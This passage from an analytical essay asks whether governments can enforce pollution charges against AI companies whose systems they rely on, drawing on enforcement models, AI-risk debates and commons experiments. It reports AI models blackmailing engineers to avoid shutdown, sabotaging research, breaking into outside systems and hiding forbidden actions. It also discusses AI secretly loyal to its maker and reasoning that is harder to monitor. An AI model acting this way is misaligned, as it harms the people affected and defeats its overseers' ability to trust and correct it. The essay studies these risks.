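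*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes the general problem as one where a state can formally assert authority over digital systems but can't verify that authority in practice. The tax office's records would look complete, so an outsider checking them would need a figure from another source, such as a gas bill, a satellite image or a monitor from another manufacturer. A state that keeps a few such sources can catch large errors fairly cheaply, because the fuel that a big plant burns is hard to hide.

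A supplier can also refuse, by withholding a service or slowing it down, though an open refusal is easy to notice. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what an army is able to do, and the same is true of a tax office or a court. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how, during an episode over export controls, businesses lost access to Anthropic's models on several major cloud platforms at once because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

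Slow service is much harder to interpret than open refusal. In *Fault Lines* (2026), digital managers at British councils complained that AI suppliers were unresponsive when asked for features designed for local government. Nothing suggests that those suppliers were punishing anyone. But where slow service is normal, a tax office can't easily tell whether a six-week delay in repairing its audit software is a reprisal. A contract helps only with open refusal. American officials have been preparing procurement rules under which AI vendors would grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Such a clause would stop a vendor from forbidding the use of its AI to audit the vendor's own plants, but it wouldn't ensure prompt repairs.

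The threat of punishment can lose credibility without the supplier doing anything, because the state decides not to punish a firm whose service it can't do without. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep both the legal authority and the physical access to switch a system off, but find it increasingly hard to do so because they have no workable alternative. An outsider would see no outage, missing data or threat, only the absence of a fine, which would look the same if the regulator were captured or the firm were honest. One check is to compare plants that have similar emissions when measured by satellite. If a plant whose owner supplies the tax office never pays a penalty and its neighbour often does, officials are treating them differently, though the comparison can't show whether the officials are afraid of losing the software or merely friendly with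 the company.

### A supplier that escapes most of its audits

False measurement, refusal and lost credibility all reduce *p*, the chance in Harford's model that a hidden tonne of emissions leads to a penalty. The following hypothetical example extends the model using invented audit rates.

Suppose the state plans to audit every firm with probability *p* = 0.5, but only some of the planned audits of the firm that supplies the audit system go ahead. If 40 percent do, *p* for that firm falls to 0.2, and if 10 percent do, it falls to 0.05. The tax rate, penalties and cost of cutting emissions don't change.

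| Planned audits that go ahead | *p* | True emissions (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) | Average tax and penalties | Firm's total cost, including cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | $2,200 | $3,000 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 65.7 | 0 | $1,389 | $1,977 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 89.1 | 0 | $575 | $635 |

If 40 percent of the audits go ahead, the state loses more than a third of its revenue from the firm, but pollution rises by less than a tenth. If only 10 percent go ahead, the charge has largely failed, because the firm has undone almost three-quarters of its 40-tonne cut.

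The supplier's risk could fall to 40 percent of the intended level without a dramatic breakdown. If the software wrongly cleared the supplier in one audit out of five, and officials dropped half of the remaining cases for fear of a dispute, the supplier would face 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, of the intended risk. The model exaggerates the underreporting, because a company that ran a gas-fired data centre and reported no emissions would attract attention. A real supplier would probably report a believable figure and pay some tax on it.

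How much this matters depends on how much the suppliers pollute. If one of the hundred firms is a supplier at the 10 percent rate, total emissions under the tax rise from 6,000 tonnes to 6,029. Emissions are higher under permits, even if the other 99 firms comply fully, because the supplier buys no permits. The other firms use all 6,000, and the supplier's 89 tonnes bring the total to 6,089. If the supplier owned 30 of the hundred plants, and the state penalised each plant separately, the totals would be about 6,870 tonnes under the tax and 8,670 under permits.

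### When the state would carry out its threat

The 10 percent rate assumes that officials back down, but they won't always. A firm believes a threat of punishment only if the state would gain more from punishing it than it would lose. Let *B* be what the state gains, *q* the chance that the supplier responds by withdrawing its service, and *L* the cost of managing without the service until a replacement works. The threat is credible when

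*B* > *q* × *L*

An inspected firm that has hidden 60 tonnes owes $6,000. Suppose the state would lose $50,000 in uncollected taxes each day without its audit system and would need 180 days to replace it. *L* is then $9 million, and a 1 percent chance that the supplier withdraws the system costs the state $90,000 on average, fifteen times what it would collect from the firm. If a tested backup could take over within a day, *L* would be $50,000 and the same risk would cost $500, so the state would still gain by billing the firm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching. These would strengthen the state's position even if it never used them, as long as the supplier knew they existed.

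*B* can be larger than the fine. If other firms conclude that big companies don't have to pay, the state could lose revenue from all of them, which may justify punishing one supplier at a loss. But a cement works that supplies nothing to the tax office may not expect the same leniency, and then the state gains less from punishing the supplier.

A supplier that withdrew would lose a customer. In the table, the firm saves $2,365 a year when its audits fall from 100 percent to 10 percent of the intended number. A company ten thousand times larger, with costs and penalties in proportion, would save about $24 million. If it made a profit of $50 million a year from its government contracts, it would not give them up to save that amount, and officials who understood this could ignore a threat to leave. The company could still work slowly or leave an error in its favor uncorrected, since it might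 do either without losing the contract.

The US Department of War showed in 2026 that a government can act against an AI supplier whose product it uses. Anthropic's contracts barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded terms allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. By 6 March the department had declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion two to one in September.

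This counts against the claim that states never dare to punish a supplier. But establishing that the department, and not a vendor, decides how the military uses AI mattered far more to the department than an unpaid pollution bill would. It allowed up to six months for the removal, which suggests that doing without Claude was not easy. And few other governments have domestic suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the combined share of the United States and China at about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked foundation models come from the two countries. A smaller state that punishes a foreign supplier may have to rely on another foreign supplier for help.

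### Rivals, and systems the supplier can't control

If several companies could do the work, the state could have one company's software audit another's plants. A company that exposed a competitor's hidden emissions might win the competitor's contract. This would make false measurement much riskier.

But competitors also owe the charge, and two companies that audit each other can both save money by being lenient. A company gains from exposing a rival only if the contract is worth more than the harm the rival can do in return. There may also be too few rivals. Council staff in *Fault Lines* described a market with very few specialist providers. Microsoft's contracts since 2018 came to more than £1 billion, nearly three times those of Palantir, the second-largest supplier. Even a competitor that proves a reading was wrong can't make a frightened tax office send the bill.

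A company can also supply a system without controlling what it does. Tax offices have long used spreadsheets and operating systems from companies they tax, and a spreadsheet calculates its maker's bill the same way as anyone else's. AI could be much the same if the state ran its own copy of a model, chose when to update it and could go back to an earlier version. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* favours models that an army can replace, and notes that guidance on public purchasing increasingly stresses version control and the right to undo an update. A company that had no access to the system after delivery would have to build in any bias in its own favour beforehand, and would risk one of its engineers revealing it.

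In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI systems inside a government or an army could be loyal to the people who made them, perhaps secretly, and that a small group could use such systems to seize power. In the past a coup needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. An AI system would need much less loyalty to help its maker escape an emission charge. It would only have to audit one taxpayer a little less thoroughly, and a tester would find that harder to distinguish from ordinary error than help with a coup. The damage would also be much smaller, and a few inspectors with their own instruments could limit it.

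### Whether officials would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out people's resistance. In the paper's account, he argues, feedback loops only ever make matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects strikes, political movements and open conflict, with different outcomes in different countries. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so the EU and China need not follow the American path.

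If he is right, a supplier that visibly escaped its pollution bill could provoke a public backlash, which would give the government more to gain from punishing it. But Jedlička also imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and who defend it. They would give the government more to lose from punishing the supplier, much as the dependent public does in Critch's story. Resistance therefore makes the outcome harder to predict, but doesn't clearly favour the tax office.

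Davidson raises a different doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once governments no longer need their labour, but he can't see how the leaders of governments and AI companies would lose theirs unless the AI was misaligned, meaning it did not try to do what they wanted. He points out that governments can regulate companies, and that only a few states and a few big AI companies would have to coordinate. He asks for concrete cases in which the pressure to do something harmful is strong, and gives heavy emissions as an example.

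The extended model offers one such case, with moderate pressure. The supplier gains about $24 a year for each tonne it would emit without regulation, which is hardly enough to overpower a determined government. That supports Davidson, as far as an invented example can. But the sum may also be too small for a minister to risk a dispute over, so a supplier could avoid its bills for years while the government's leaders kept control of everything they cared about.

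In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit asked why formal power should keep translating into real power. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in these duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he no longer decides what it charges or how the revenue is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and James II lost his throne.

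The objection is fair as history, though for a tax it is more telling that the collectors kept collecting while the people they answered to changed. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to put the institution's interests above those of the people nominally in charge of it. Davidson answers that those people would foresee this and change the AI's goals.

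## The case that states stay in command if their AI obeys them

Davidson's answer depends on leaders noticing in time that an AI system serves someone else, and on their still being able to change it. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that the leaders of powerful states would manage both if their AI was honest with them. He was commenting on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March that year. In the same comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a state gives up very little by showing restraint. Critch replied to both.

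### A few governments with most of the power

Shulman started from the size of the great powers' economies. The American economy was then worth more than $20 trillion a year. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together came to more than $40 trillion, and China to more than $14 trillion. Combined, they made up about 42 percent of the world economy, which he put at more than $130 trillion. Their true share was probably higher, because his world figure seems to be adjusted for price differences between countries and the national figures don't seem to be. AI and computing were even more concentrated. Only a handful of governments would therefore have to agree to force a slowdown.

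These governments have legal authority over the AI companies and the physical power to coerce them. Shulman pointed out that they already regulate companies, and invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He expected them to act if their AI advisers warned them that unregulated AI was about to kill everyone, themselves included. Inside each country, the advisers would also help the government detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company to overthrow it.

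The one exception he allowed was that AI might let tiny firms or countries match the great powers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could stop them. A firm in that position could turn the bailiffs away, like the well-defended companies in Critch's Production Web story.

Only part of this argument applies to an emission charge. A government that can put down a coup can seize a data centre, so the last two steps of the enforcement chain look safe. But an army can't tell how many tonnes a plant emits, and it can't enforce the correct charge if the tax office has recorded the wrong figure.

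The motive carries over even less well. Shulman contrasted the will to avoid extinction, which he likened to the will to avoid nuclear war, with the altruism that good climate policy demands. A carbon tax is climate policy, so a government could have all the power Shulman describes and still not care enough to collect one, though it would then be unwilling rather than unable.

### What restraint costs

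In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules have to relax them or fall behind. Christiano thought this pressure was far too weak to matter. Suppose one country reinvests 95 percent of its income and spends the rest on keeping its people safe and comfortable, while everyone else reinvests 99 percent. He estimated that the country's share of the world economy would fall by about half by the time that economy had grown 10,000-fold.

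The loss is smaller than that if growth is proportional to saving, which strengthens Christiano's case. When the world economy grows by a factor of *G*, the country's economy grows by a factor of *G* to the power 95/99. If *G* is 10,000, the country grows about 6,900-fold and keeps 69 percent of its original share of the world economy. The share would halve only after the world economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

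| Country's saving rate (others save 99%) | Share kept after 100-fold growth | Share kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 95% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Christiano's example depends on the ratio between the two rates, so it still applies even though nobody saves 99 percent today. A country that invests 24 percent of its income while others invest 25 percent is in almost the same position. It loses a little under 3 percent of its share each time the world economy doubles.

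An emission charge would usually cost a country less than this, because most of what firms pay stays in the country. The firm in the first worked example loses $3,200 a year, but $2,400 of that goes to the treasury, which can invest it or cut another tax. The country as a whole gives up only the $800 spent on cutting emissions, and it avoids $1,600 of harm. If the harm comes from smoke that falls on its own people, the country comes out ahead. Carbon dioxide does its harm all over the world, so a country that suffers a tenth of it gets back only $160 for its $800. Acting alone would leave that country with a small net loss of $640 a year.

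Christiano assumes in his arithmetic that a country keeps what it saves. He recognised that a rival might take it by force, and thought war and insecure property were the most likely ways for competition to do harm. He also expected low-tax countries to gain on others even more slowly than high savers would. That is doubtful for data centres, since a company can compare tax rates before deciding where to build the next one.

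### Small steps that nobody stops

Critch agreed that looking after humans would take few resources in the long run. But he worried about the early years, when he expected organisations that cared only about growth and power to pull ahead quickly. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that puts efficiency first emerges in one of them, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of the two cultures to meet and regulate it. The group makes its culture more productive, and by the time the leaders are alarmed, they have little power to stop it. The other culture then copies the group to keep up.

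Much of this disagreement depends on how much caution slows growth, and neither man had a figure for that. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, Christiano's careful country grows by about 2.9 percent, and its share of the world economy takes nearly 600 years to halve. If caution instead reduced annual growth by two percentage points, the share would halve in about 35 years. Christiano was thinking of the cost of feeding and protecting people, which is small for a rich economy. Critch was thinking of the time spent waiting for people to approve decisions, which could slow growth a lot if competitors' machines decide in seconds.

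Christiano also asked why the group would win, since people who care about human welfare can save and invest too. Critch answered that the easiest way for others to gain influence would be to copy the group or invest in it, and that the copies would cooperate across borders. Christiano doubted this. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose money if it gave its methods to Chinese competitors, so he saw no reason for two countries' industries to cooperate better than their governments. Critch thought automated companies might be quicker to find deals that suited both sides.

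His small steps are easier to believe in a tax office than in the story about extinction. A minister is unlikely to intervene when the office lets software choose which plants to visit, stops visiting plants the software has cleared, or leaves a retired inspector's post empty. Each decision saves money and may be sensible, but together they can leave nobody in the office who knows how to take a sample from a chimney. Training new inspectors could take years, which is slower than the government would like but far from the point of no return that Critch described.

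Critch put the chance at 10 percent or more this century of a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single takeover of the world at 3 percent at most. He had lowered both of these personal estimates over the previous three years because computer scientists were discussing the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

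Shulman gave no number of his own. He conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with honest advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he could not see how competition between companies would lead to catastrophe unless AI was badly failing to do what companies and governments wanted.

Another commenter described an AI that is loyal but incompetent. A government lets its AI make military decisions because it has done well at other work. The AI recommends a policy of instant retaliation that it sincerely believes is safe, and a war follows. Shulman replied that an AI trusted with so much would probably forecast such a risk well. The commenter still thought leaders might misjudge what their systems were good at. Tax officials could easily make this mistake, because an audit system can write excellent reports and still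 be poor at spotting a plant that burns coal at night.

### Whom the state's AI works for

Shulman's argument depends more on intent alignment than on armies and economies. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or body it works for wants. A government that doesn't know it is in danger has no reason to use its army. Shulman asked only that a government's AI not blatantly lie to it about the approaching end of humanity.

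When a company sells AI to a tax office, though, the AI could be working for either of them. A system that faithfully does what its maker wants is also intent-aligned, and the tax office has to fear such a system. Shulman assumed that the advisers would be aligned with government officials or their supporters. For a state with enforcement dependence, that assumption needs proof more than any other.

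The tax office also needs a more honest AI than Shulman asked for. Hiding the end of the world would take an enormous lie, which other evidence might well expose. But an AI might be slightly lenient toward its maker's plants and still warn the government faithfully of a coup.

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how good alignment has to be. Critch saw it as a matter of degree and warned against treating almost perfect as perfect. He noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays 1. Christiano was content to talk about degrees but thought some of the systems in Critch's examples had plainly failed. One was an automated chief executive that kept its board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wanted.

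Critch's multiplication applies where one failure ruins everything, which isn't the case in tax collection. If an office makes a million assessments and 99.99 percent are right, it sends out 100 wrong bills, which it can correct on appeal. Appeals don't help when the errors all favour the supplier, as with the cheating plants that the audit software missed, because the supplier won't appeal against a bill that is too low.

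### How well developers control their models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of whether a developer could deliver AI that reliably serves the state. It describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples it fell to about 1 percent.

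The model did just as well when trained on something quite different, conversations in which it advised users on their own ethical problems. This training took 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the earlier examples, and the model also behaved better on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles generalises better than showing a model what to do.

This is encouraging for Shulman, because a tax office needs a system that stays honest in cases its developer never thought of. But in the same research, training on cases close to the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. One production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached a blackmail rate near zero this way and still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors. A supplier could therefore show a government an excellent score, and the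 government would learn little from it about how the system would treat an unusual plant.

A model's name can also affect its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage fictional cancer research when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Later training may have removed this weakness, but a tax office that buys a model and gives it a new name and role should test it in that role.

A state that tries to make a model its own, but controls only the last stage of training, may not know what its training examples are teaching. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, which sets out how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

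It may also become harder to tell when a model is going wrong. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team is developing methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. For now, the companies that build the models are best placed to use these methods, so a tax office might have to ask its supplier whether the model is loyal.

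None of this research tested whether a company could make a model favour that company. Poor control over the model would also be a problem for a dishonest supplier, since a bias it trained in might show up where it didn't want it. But favouring a few known plants is a narrow task, and direct training seems best at producing narrow behaviour. It is harder to train a model to be honest in every case, and harder to verify that it is.

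A tax office can run a simple test for bias without understanding the model, by submitting the same plant's data under different owners' names and seeing whether the bill changes. This would catch a crude bias, but a model might still identify the plant from its location or fuel use.

### Europe's powers over AI companies

Recent events in Europe support Shulman's other claim, that large governments can still make AI companies answer to them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

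A fine of that size would be large enough to enforce an emission charge, if the Act covered emissions. Suppose an AI company has a turnover of €20 billion and owes €200 million for emitting 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The largest possible fine would be €600 million. If the company had to pay both the fine and the charge when caught, it would lose €800 million. That would deter a risk-neutral owner from evading the charge as long as the chance of having to pay was above one in four.

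The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the first test of the rules. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

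The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October.

So far, the Commission has shown that it can question two of the most powerful AI companies and get replies. Both companies had already made the incidents public, so it is unclear what would happen if a company kept quiet. The Commission is in a similar position to the American officials in the late 1960s who had to ask factories for their emission figures, except that it can threaten a large fine, though it has not yet imposed one. The American government has gone further by excluding Anthropic from military work, but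 that was in a dispute over control of weapons.

### Force against a data centre

If a company refused to pay a fine, the state could act against its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, whether by secret cyberattacks or by strikes on data centres. They are writing about rival states. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, they argue, its rivals could wreck the attempt, and fear of this should discourage any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and letting other states see what goes on in them.

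A government could shut down a company's data centre on its own territory without using missiles. A data centre is a large building that the police can find, and it needs a constant supply of power, which a court could order the electricity or gas supplier to cut off. This makes an AI company easier to coerce than a business whose assets are all patents and bank accounts.

But the state's own systems may run in the same building. In the earlier example, losing the audit system would cost the state $9 million, far more than the $6,000 the firm owed. If the firm were ten thousand times larger, with penalties in proportion, it would owe $60 million, and the state would gain by enforcing the bill even if it was certain to lose the audit system. Large polluters are therefore worth confronting when small ones are not, unless the state depends on them for much more. If the same company also ran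 the courts and police, and losing all these systems cost the state $180 million, enforcing the bill would pay only if the chance of losing them was below one in three.

Geography also limits the threat. A company with data centres in several countries can move some of its work when one closes. A small state whose tax office uses a model running abroad has no data centre at home to disconnect, and nobody would believe a threat to bomb a foreign one over a pollution bill. The state could still fine the company's local subsidiary or keep the company out of its market, but losing a small market is a much weaker threat than losing Europe's. Shulman's argument was about the great powers, and it is least reassuring for the states that have to buy their AI from them.

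## The case that polluters can bind one another without a sovereign

A state that can't coerce an AI company might still get cleaner air if polluters held one another to a promise to emit less. They would need a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it would be worse off breaking it. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes dismissed such promises, writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that people need a sovereign they all fear, because whoever keeps a promise first can't be sure that the others will keep theirs.

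Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this claim in a laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Ostrom knew of many farmers and fishers who had shared water or fishing grounds for generations without an outside enforcer. The experiments let the three researchers study promises and punishments separately.

### A commons in the laboratory

In each round, eight people at computers divided tokens between two investments. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other was a commons, in which every extra token lowered the return on all the rest. If the group put *X* tokens into the commons, each token there returned 23 − 0.25*X* cents.

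The group did best with 36 tokens in the commons. Each token then returned 14 cents, 9 cents more than in the fixed investment, for a total gain of $3.24 a round. But a player with four tokens in the commons would gain 7.75 cents by adding a fifth, while the other seven players would together lose 8 cents. A firm that emits one more tonne is in the same position. According to Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), game theory predicts that selfish players will keep adding tokens until the commons holds 64. The total gain would then be $1.28 a round.

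The researchers then varied what players could do to one another. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports the results, including those from a later experiment in which groups could design their own fines.

| What players could do | Tokens each per round | Share of the greatest possible gain | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 10 | 37% | – |
| Decide alone | 25 | −3% | – |
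| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another without talking | 25 | 39% (before the cost of fining) | – |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85% (69% after the cost of fining) | – |
| Set their own fines: four groups that agreed | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Set their own fines: two groups that did not | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talking helped a great deal, though it should have made no difference because players still decided anonymously and nobody enforced their agreements. Players often brought an unidentified cheat back into line by scolding the "scumbucket". Fines alone were disappointing, because players paid 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from somebody else, and these costs wiped out the group's gains. A few players fined for greed seem to have taken revenge on the most restrained players, whom they suspected of imposing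 the fines.

Hobbes was therefore wrong about these groups, but the experimenters had done much of what a sovereign would do. In the rounds with fines, the computer showed what each player had invested and deducted every fine, so nobody could hide an investment or refuse to pay. Overuse also harmed the players themselves.

Ostrom's field cases had no such computer. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed themselves, 18 performed well. In long-lasting systems, the users watch one another or appoint monitors who answer to them, and they punish a first offence lightly. A weak state can make matters worse. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which cancelled the villagers' own rules, and then lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones. Ostrom still wanted larger bodies to settle conflicts and regulate the more global resources.

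### When a firm keeps its promise

Game theorists explain such cooperation by the parties' repeated dealings with each other. A party keeps its promise if the immediate gain from cheating is smaller than the present value of the future cooperation it would lose.

Suppose ten firms like the one in the earlier examples can each cut emissions from 100 tonnes a year to 60 for $800. Suppose also, for now, that the $40 of harm from each tonne falls entirely on the ten firms, at $4 each. If all ten cut, each avoids $1,600 of harm and is $800 a year better off.

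A firm that secretly goes back to 100 tonnes saves the $800 but does itself $160 of extra harm, so it gains $640 a year. If the others find out after a year and abandon the agreement for good, it loses $800 in every later year. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. The firm keeps its promise if

640 ≤ 800 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 800 × δ/(1 − δ)

When δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is $7,200, so cheating is a poor bargain. It pays only for a very impatient firm, with a δ below about 0.44. More generally, if cheating brings *g* a year until the others detect it after *D* years, and costs *L* a year from then on, the firm keeps its promise if

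δ^*D* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*)

Slow detection weakens the agreement because a cheat profits for longer and is punished later. With δ at 0.9, the agreement among the ten firms holds as long as they catch a cheat within 7.7 years. Satellites and machine learning can probably find a large polluter much sooner, so AI helps on this point.

The number of firms matters mainly because somebody has to look for cheats. One cheat costs each of the other firms $160 a year in a group of ten, but only $16 in a group of a hundred that shares the same $40 of harm per tonne. If watching a rival costs $100 a year, a firm in the smaller group might do it, but one in the larger group would leave it to somebody else. The hundred firms could pay for a joint inspector, though each would prefer that the others pay.

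Most smoke harms people who don't own the plant, and this changes the result more than anything else. In the next table, there are still ten firms and $40 of harm per tonne, but part of the harm falls on outsiders.

| Share of the harm that falls on the ten firms | Yearly gain from cheating | Yearly loss if the agreement ends | Longest workable delay in detection (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $640 | $800 | 7.7 years |
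| 75% | $680 | $400 | 4.4 years |
| 60% | $704 | $160 | 1.9 years |
| 50% | $720 | $0 | none |
| 0% | $800 | none (each firm saves $800) | none |

When half or more of the harm falls on outsiders, even instant detection can't save the agreement, because the firms lose nothing when it ends. They might settle for a weaker one. If the firms bear half the harm, a tonne of emissions costs the ten of them $20 in total, so they would do best to cut 20 tonnes each, but if they bear none of it, they would cut nothing.

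The automated companies in Critch's extinction story belong in the bottom row. A firm that doesn't need breathable air or farmland has no reason of its own to punish another firm for destroying them, even if it can detect every tonne of emissions and ruin any rival. Companies today have owners and staff who need breathable air, so a company that serves their interests takes some of the harm into account. But the owners are usually a small part of the population and can live upwind of the pollution.

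### Boycotts without police

Abandoning an agreement to punish a cheat also hurts everyone who kept it. Refusing to trade with the cheat is a more targeted punishment. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, built a theory of law on this idea in *What Is Law?* (2012).

Their model has a seller, two buyers and no police. The seller can cheat either buyer, and only a boycott by both is costly enough to prevent it. Suppose the seller gains $100 by cheating one buyer and loses $60 for each buyer who stays away. It still comes out $40 ahead if one buyer boycotts, but loses $20 if both do. A joint boycott requires the buyer who wasn't cheated to give up purchases she wants to make. She has reason to do so only if she expects the other buyer to do the same for her, and the two may disagree about what counts as cheating.

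Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that publicly decides which acts are wrong. It can't punish anyone, but its decisions let each buyer know when the other is likely to join a boycott. Its rules have to be clear, stable and general enough for both buyers to see that the same rules will protect them later.

On this theory, a court without bailiffs could still deter an AI company if the company's bank and electricity supplier stopped dealing with it after a judgment against it. The bank might well join a boycott of a firm that broke its contracts, because the bank relies on contracts too. It is harder to see why an automated supplier would give up a good customer over pollution. The supplier would have to value the court for other reasons and believe that ignoring one judgment would weaken the court's others.

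### Would AI firms protect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks something like this could protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that humans should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether both live under the same law. He compares facing the far future to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, they have a reason not to rob humans.

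In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. They argue that without these rights, humans and AI systems with conflicting goals are each tempted to attack first. The rights would give both sides something to lose, which means a larger *L* in the repeated game.

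These arguments fail if AI systems can protect their own property while ignoring everyone else's, and history gives some reason to think they can. American courts in the nineteenth century protected settlers' titles to land while the government was taking land from Native Americans. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court refused to recognise titles that private buyers had acquired directly from Native nations, and this did not cause property rights among the settlers to collapse.

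Clean air is harder to protect than land, because nobody owns it. A law that fully secured people's houses and savings could still allow firms to fill the air with smoke. Even emission permits may not count as property. When Congress created the sulphur dioxide market, it specified in the law that a permit was not a property right, which left the government free to cancel permits later.

Trade gives firms a more direct reason for restraint, since sick customers buy less. Suppose that each tonne, on top of its $40 of harm to the public, lowers the ten firms' combined profits by $4. The firms would then gain by agreeing to cut 4 tonnes each, a tenth of the cut that the harm justifies. This incentive would shrink further if the firms traded mostly with one another.

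### Private regulators

The economist Samuel Hammond expects businesses to take over much regulation if the American government fails to adapt to AI. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he imagines that by the early 2030s agencies can no longer keep track of the economy, the tax service audits a shrinking share of returns, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. Companies move their disputes to private arbitration, where AI judges decide within an afternoon. Consumers come to trust AI underwriters, which monitor producers automatically and vouch for the safety of food and other products.

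He cites ride-sharing as his precedent. He writes that in cities such as New York, taxis fell from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in five years, as passengers moved to apps that enforce good conduct through ratings and monitoring.

Ratings work for taxis because the person who suffers from a bad driver is also the customer. The neighbours of a gas-fired data centre aren't its customers, so they can't punish it with a bad rating. An underwriter would charge a dirty plant more only if the neighbours could make the plant pay compensation, and for that they need a court whose judgments somebody enforces.

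Hammond expects private bodies to deal with some externalities, mostly by keeping them out. In the future he describes, cities scan vehicles at checkpoints and test waste water for engineered pathogens. A rich city could perhaps filter its indoor air too, but people outside would still breathe the smoke, and checkpoints can't stop carbon dioxide. Hammond presents these private measures as a forecast of what happens by default, and hopes instead for a government that keeps up with AI.

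### Treaties between states

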